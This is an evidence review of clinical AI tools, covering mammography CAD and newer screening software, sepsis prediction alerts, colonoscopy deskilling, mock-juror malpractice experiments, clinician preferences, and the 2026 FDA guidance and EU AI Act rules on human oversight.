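Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two large studies of mammography after the introduction of computer-aided detection (CAD). The first, published in 2007, covered 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

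*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) describes the second study, which covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. After adoption, the false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9%. Radiologists found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 3.6 before, and the invasive cancers they found were no smaller or less advanced. There may have been fewer cancers to find in the later years, so the fall in detection does not prove that CAD made radiologists miss cancers.

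Not every study agreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study by Gromet in which CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. Fenton told Yee that most of the favourable studies were small and that radiologists in a study may follow the instructions for the software more strictly than in daily work. Gromet's study was large, with 231,221 mammograms, but it also relied on a comparison with earlier years.

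Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with CAD to mammograms read without it, rather than making a before-and-after comparison. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read from 2003 to 2009, and used cancer registries to find the women who were diagnosed within a year. Of these radiologists, 107 had read both with and without CAD, typically because they read for some sites that had it and others that did not.

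| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the 107 who worked both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) made no detectable difference overall. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change this result, so inexperience does not explain it. Radiologists did find more in situ cancers with CAD (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.9), which are the cancers most likely to be overdiagnosed.

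The lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists is worrying because it comes from comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without CAD. The odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). However, the interval's upper limit is close to 1, and these radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which at the usual rate would include about 225 cancers. The sites with CAD may also have had more difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. They are more confident that CAD, which costs over $400 million a year, brought no benefit.

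### Why nearly every mark was false

Suppose a CAD program marks 90% of cancers and places one false mark on every two images. Marks this accurate helped radiologists in the laboratory experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A screening examination has four images, so 1,000 women have 4,000 images and about 2,000 false marks. If five of the women have cancer, the program marks four or five of the cancers, so about one mark in 450 is correct.

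The positive predictive value is higher when counted by woman instead of by mark. If the false marks fall at random, about 86% of healthy women have at least one. The positive predictive value is then about 0.5% with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and 0.9% with the 9 per 1,000 implied by England's figures. In an experiment where half the women have cancer, it would be 51%.

A mark somewhere on the mammogram barely changes the odds that the woman has cancer, multiplying them by 0.90/0.86, or 1.04. Only the location of a mark can help, and the radiologist has to judge each location herself.

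Most of the correct marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) are on cancers the radiologist would have found anyway. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, it would reveal about one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about five useful marks and at least 10,000 false ones, so it is reasonable for her to get into the habit of ignoring the marks.

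Newer programs learn from very large collections of images, and their makers can set them to raise far fewer flags, so they will not necessarily have the problem with excess flags that made CAD fail. The MASAI trial also provides better evidence for newer software than CAD had when American clinics adopted it. As with CAD, however, reader studies and tests on stored cases do not predict how the newer programs will perform in practice.

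### Two thresholds in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme, tested a program called Vara with one threshold for reassurance and another for warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the team work for the company that makes Vara.

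Two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus conference discussed any case that either found suspicious. The program tagged examinations as "normal" if they scored below the lower threshold, which the company had set to cover about 60% of women. The higher threshold, set at about 1.5%, controlled a "safety net". If a radiologist judged an examination above this threshold unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and she had to accept or reject the alert. Examinations between the thresholds received neither a tag nor an alert.

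In the group read with AI, 260,739 women, the safety net produced these results:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the higher threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because a reader had seen nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with roughly one useful mark in several thousand for the older software. Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. The true number is probably lower, because the other radiologist may already have flagged some of them. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, but finding out how many would require longer follow-up.

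The program tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. If nobody had read the tagged examinations, the screening programme would have missed those 20 cancers, about 1% of the cancers it found. It would also have avoided 1,885 false alarms and the reading of more than 150,000 examinations. These figures leave out cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

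The tag may have made radiologists less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group, compared with 0.23 in the control group. But they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000 compared with 10.8), the opposite of what would happen if the tag had falsely reassured them. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference in detection could be due to chance or to differences between the radiologists.

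### Who chose to use the program in Germany

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each examination whether to open it in the viewer with the AI. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers opened it there. Some radiologists used this viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and partly because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same software.

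This habit left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the pair of readers and whether the program had tagged the examination as normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
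| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted increase in detection was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), more than double the unadjusted increase. The adjustment also turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Both changes may be correct, since radiologists who recall many women may have used the program more. But the conclusion that detection rose without extra recalls depends on the adjustment.

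Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. They estimated an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the safety-net threshold, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This difference hints at a remaining bias, since the AI group may have had more cancers to find even among examinations with comparable tags. Differences between sites could also explain it.

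More than half of the gain in detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

### Checking scans after the radiologist

The safety net is one way of using AI as a check after the human read. Because the radiologist has already made her decision, the alert can add a recall but cannot prevent one. She may still read less carefully because she knows the check will follow.

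AI can also act as an additional reader that refers cases to another person for review. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this use in Hungarian breast screening. After two radiologists had read a mammogram, the program could send the case for further review. These extra reviews found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women across three stages of the rollout. Several of the researchers worked for the program's maker.

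In August 2026, a Chinese-led team reported a similar check for liver scans in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues). The team used a program called LiON on CT scans from 10,333 patients in routine care. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, radiologists read the scans while the program analysed them separately, and a senior radiologist or an expert panel settled any disagreement.

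The process found 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists. Finding one overlooked malignancy in about 690 patients is useful if it takes little extra work, which depends on how many disagreements the senior radiologists had to review.

The trial had no control group. Some of the overlooked lesions might have been found at the next scan, or by a second radiologist without AI. It is also unclear how many of the 15 patients lived longer or had better treatment because of the earlier finding. Zhang and colleagues call for comparative studies.

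Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT* describes a trial planned for 40,000 patients that had not begun recruiting in August 2026. Radiologists at each centre will see the AI's results on some days, after saving their own assessment, and will work without the AI on other days. The main outcome will be missed malignant lesions. The trial will test whether AI-assisted reading is no worse than ordinary reading, and the researchers will also look for improvements.

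### Sepsis alerts that staff ignored

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour that treatment is delayed, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic records of many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an independent team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, with an alert threshold of 6. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis and 17% of those who did not, and only 12% of its flags were correct.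 The area under the ROC curve was 0.63.

Based on these figures, about 6.6% of the patients had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the model would flag 180 patients, 22 with sepsis and 158 without, and miss another 44 who had it. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 44, but it would also add many false alarms because the model ranks patients so poorly.

Results varied at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies covering 922,754 patients and found an area under the curve of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers had used alert thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

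Part of the gap may arise because the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. A score that rises after the order can look accurate in the records without giving the doctor new information. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an analysis in which the model's performance was 87% over the whole stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably areas under the curve, in which case the last one is barely better than chance.

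At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe. Researchers call this alert fatigue, a form of the cry-wolf effect. If the alerts covered a third of sepsis patients and staff responded to 13% of those alerts, the model could affect the care of about 4% of sepsis patients. The two figures come from different studies, so the 4% only illustrates how low sensitivity and low compliance multiply.

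### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and trains it on each hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems that were already using it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each. The last column is calculated from their figures.

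| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon | 29 | 88% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 94% | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 96% | 20% | 5% |

The new model was better than the old one at all four hospitals. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, whose flags were correct only 7% to 14% of the time at the same sensitivity. But a hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold. With MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the new model would detect fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, and probably far fewer.

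The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. Counting these cases as missed lowers the model's sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. Many of these patients may have been so obviously ill that no alert was needed.

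In patients who had sepsis, the first high score typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis). That gives staff time to act if they notice the alert among the others. Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, one patient can trigger many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead of patients, they found that only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. They suggest silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first.

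A live alert can also alter the records that researchers use to judge it. If a doctor responds to a correct alert with early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the alert counts as false. But the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could help the patient meet that definition. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four health systems, which suggests that neither effect was large, although the two could have cancelled out.

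By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Prompt responses to TREWS

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better reputation. Clinicians using it evaluate the alert and confirm whether they suspect sepsis. In a study of five hospitals published in 2022, Adams and colleagues followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

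Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't. Nobody randomised the patients or the responses. Some later accounts still treat the result as proof that the alert saves lives. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites it as evidence that such alerts can improve outcomes, and Mirugwe calls the study a trial.

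Doctors may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has typical signs, and such cases are also easier to treat. Suppose that 12% of patients with typical signs and 20% of those with unusual signs die, however quickly anyone responds. If typical cases make up 70% of the quick confirmations and 30% of the slower ones, mortality will be 14.4% after quick confirmation and 17.6% after slower confirmation. This 3.2-point difference arises without any benefit from a quick response.

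The researchers adjusted for recorded patient characteristics, which should remove some of this bias. But much of what makes a case look typical at the bedside is never recorded. A well-staffed ward may also confirm alerts faster and give better care in other ways. The bias could run in the opposite direction if doctors respond fastest to the patients most likely to die, which would hide part of a real benefit.

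There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies examined what happened to patients as well as diagnostic accuracy. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. The trial is evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, a necessary step towards saving lives.

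The better results for TREWS may be partly due to its design. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians, describes the alert that TREWS replaced at one hospital, a pop-up that opened whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ damage. Mirugwe credits the developers' collaboration with nurses and intensive-care doctors. But TREWS and Epic's model differ in their data, their definitions of sepsis and the hospitals that used them, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered.

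### Detection without the tool

Doctors who get used to a tool may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this risk at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths, looking only at examinations done without the AI. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

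The drop is large enough to take seriously, but loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The two periods involved different patients, and the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. The later detection rate with the AI, 25.3%, was also below the earlier rate without it. Unless the AI was of no help, something besides skill may have changed. For instance, a busier schedule would leave less time for each examination.

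Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. She may instead have changed her habits, for example by waiting for the AI to mark a growth rather than searching every fold herself. A habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed growth does the patient just as much harm in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by randomising doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing all of them without it on comparable patients.

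The American mammography records show no sign of a similar loss. The 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD typically used it for 93% of examinations. Their sensitivity without it was 89.6%, slightly higher than the 87.3% for all radiologists reading without CAD. Some of their unaided readings may date from before they started using CAD, so the comparison is only weak evidence against a lasting effect.

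## Liability experiments, clinician surveys and rules on risk scores

Doctors can treat a score as one piece of evidence among others only if they are free to reject it. American and European rules are based on the assumption that they are, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that a missed diagnosis is harder to defend when the doctor rejected a correct flag.

### Mock jurors and rejected flags

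*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that doctors who overrule AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The article's figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 English-speaking adults in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

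Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. The researchers varied whether an AI tool had flagged the disease or had also missed it.

When the tool had flagged the disease, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Both shares were higher than when the tool had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim does not give the comparison groups' shares, so these figures alone do not show the size of the effect. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something AI has correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

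Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment. All 282 participants read about the brain bleed, which the tool had correctly flagged and the radiologist had rejected. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the tool's result.

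The gap is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, assuming groups of equal size. The radiologist who looked twice made the same mistake, and her patient suffered the same harm. Jurors may have given her credit for forming an independent opinion or for taking more care, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. AJMC (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether a second look would protect her if the tool had missed the disease too.

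In the 2025 experiment, fewer participants also sided with the plaintiff against the radiologist when they knew the tool's error rate. For a flag, the relevant error rate is the share of flags that are false, which in the 10,000-patient cohort is 86% at setting A and 95% at setting B. A juror who knows that 95 of every 100 flags at setting B are false has a good reason to excuse a doctor who rejected one.

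### How legal pressure adds false alarms

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to act on flags she would otherwise dismiss. If a miss is nine times as bad for the patient as a false alarm, the patient's interests justify an action threshold of 10%. If the doctor counts missing a flagged patient as three times as bad as that, or 27 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold for flagged patients falls to 1/(1 + 27), or 3.6%.

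The change in the doctor's threshold for acting matters most when the tool's operating threshold is low. A typical patient flagged at setting A has a 13.9% chance of disease, which would justify acting even without the change. At setting B the chance is 4.6%, which is below the patient's threshold but above the doctor's new one, so the doctor will now act on the flag unless her own findings are reassuring.

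Setting B also has far more false flags, so each rise of ten percentage points in the share she acts on adds about 198 false alarms, compared with about 50 at setting A. Some of the extra follow-up would find disease, but it would take more needless tests for each case found than the patient's own values justify.

The legal pressure on radiologists may be weaker when the tool raises no flag. Mock jurors were more lenient when the tool had agreed with the radiologist that the scan was clear. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to follow up flags than to search for disease the tool has missed.

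There is little direct evidence on how strongly doctors respond. Radiologists voiced legal worries in the German aneurysm experiment, and keeping the tool's results on file had a small effect in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment. Neither finding shows how many extra scans doctors order in practice.

### What mock juries cannot show

The 2026 participants judged a short written case and were asked only about the duty of care. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. They may also have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have prevented the harm.

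The vignettes also describe an unusual case in which the flag was correct and the patient was seriously harmed. Most flags that doctors reject are false and never lead to a lawsuit. Even after a serious error, most malpractice claims settle out of court, and Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents involving AI. The experiments therefore provide evidence that rejecting a flag makes a doctor look more blameworthy, but weaker evidence of how often she would lose a lawsuit.

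Perceptions can still affect what happens outside court. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 experiment, says such results can help a hospital decide whether to settle a claim or which workflow to adopt. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to disclose performance data, which would make error rates easier to present in court.

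### What clinicians say they want

Radiologists often distrust the kind of flag in the brain-bleed case. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about such a tool. Of these, 51% said they trusted the output when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% found the frequency of false alarms acceptable.

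Clinicians generally ask for more than a label. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) most wanted a heatmap of suspicious areas and a confidence level for each finding, and some also wanted the tool to explain its conclusion. But in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026), the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree to a probability chart.

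Clinicians also report more confidence in AI that provides explanations. In the survey *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (2026), 64% of cardiologists reported high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, compared with 84% for AI that provided explanations.

The information clinicians ask for may differ from the information they use. The radiology residents in *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) rated an explanatory map 5 out of 7 for building trust, but most looked mainly at the tool's severity score and confidence values, and only one focused mainly on the map.

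Doctors may also misjudge how much an explanation influences them. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* describes an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The influence doctors reported did not correlate with the influence the researchers measured.

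Measured performance gives little support to these preferences. Neither confidence levels nor explanations made a detectable difference in the pooled experiments described earlier. Displayed probabilities helped with skin lesions but not, on average, with chest X-rays. A hospital needs an experiment to find out which display reduces missed diagnoses, though it can reasonably ask clinicians which one they will tolerate.

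### The FDA's change of position on risk scores

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
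- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency considers that software does more than support or recommend if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive".

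The 2022 version applied this to any software that "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition", as quoted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). A program that estimated a patient's chance of having a disease at 12% was therefore a device, even if it left the decision to the doctor, but one that gave a ranked list of diagnostic options could be exempt. This gave developers a reason to leave out the probability, which a doctor needs to compare with her action threshold.

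The 2026 version drops that sentence. It adds that "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley takes this to mean that software with a single recommendation can fall outside the definition of a device, but the guidance does not go that far. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails the recommendation criterion, and that the FDA could withdraw its discretion later.

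National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The phrase fits risk scores badly, because a 12% probability is not a treatment option. Developers have to reason from the FDA's examples. The reasons in the table draw on the guidance and on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026).

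| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of future heart and circulation problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | Fails only the recommendation criterion |
| The same risk over the next 24 hours | Regulated | Too little time to review the basis |
| The same risk, using genetic variants without established relevance | Regulated | Unsuitable input data |
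| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | Fails only the recommendation criterion |
| Alert for sepsis or stroke | Regulated | Specific output for an urgent decision |
| Marks on a medical image, with an assessment of severity | Regulated | Analyses an image |

Programs that read mammograms, chest X-rays or CT scans therefore remain devices, whether they show a flag or a probability. So do sepsis alerts. The change mainly helps developers whose scores use data already in the patient's record and inform less urgent decisions.

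Miscalibrated risk scores can lead to needless treatment, as with the NICE Framingham heart-risk model. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their data and validation results so that doctors can judge whether the software suits their patients, but it does not specifically ask them to report calibration.

### Automation bias in the guidance

The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". It says this bias can lead users to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency argues that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information, so it does not exempt software for urgent decisions, however well its output is explained.

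Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern. That is weak support, but reader experiments since then have found both kinds of error. A more serious problem is that the definition covers only over-reliance. The radiologists in the large chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation does not necessarily correct that.

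### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The confusing confidence scores in the Hungarian knee experiment seem hard to reconcile with the requirement that this person be able to interpret the output correctly.

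The article does not set an operating threshold, require a tool to show probabilities, or protect a doctor from liability if she overrides a flag that proves correct.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new deadline for high-risk AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, which include Article 14.

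This part of the Act may stop applying to medical devices before then. The European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law in December 2025, and in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German association of technical inspection bodies warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The July amendment made a similar change for machinery. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, only a few of the Act's provisions now apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law instead.
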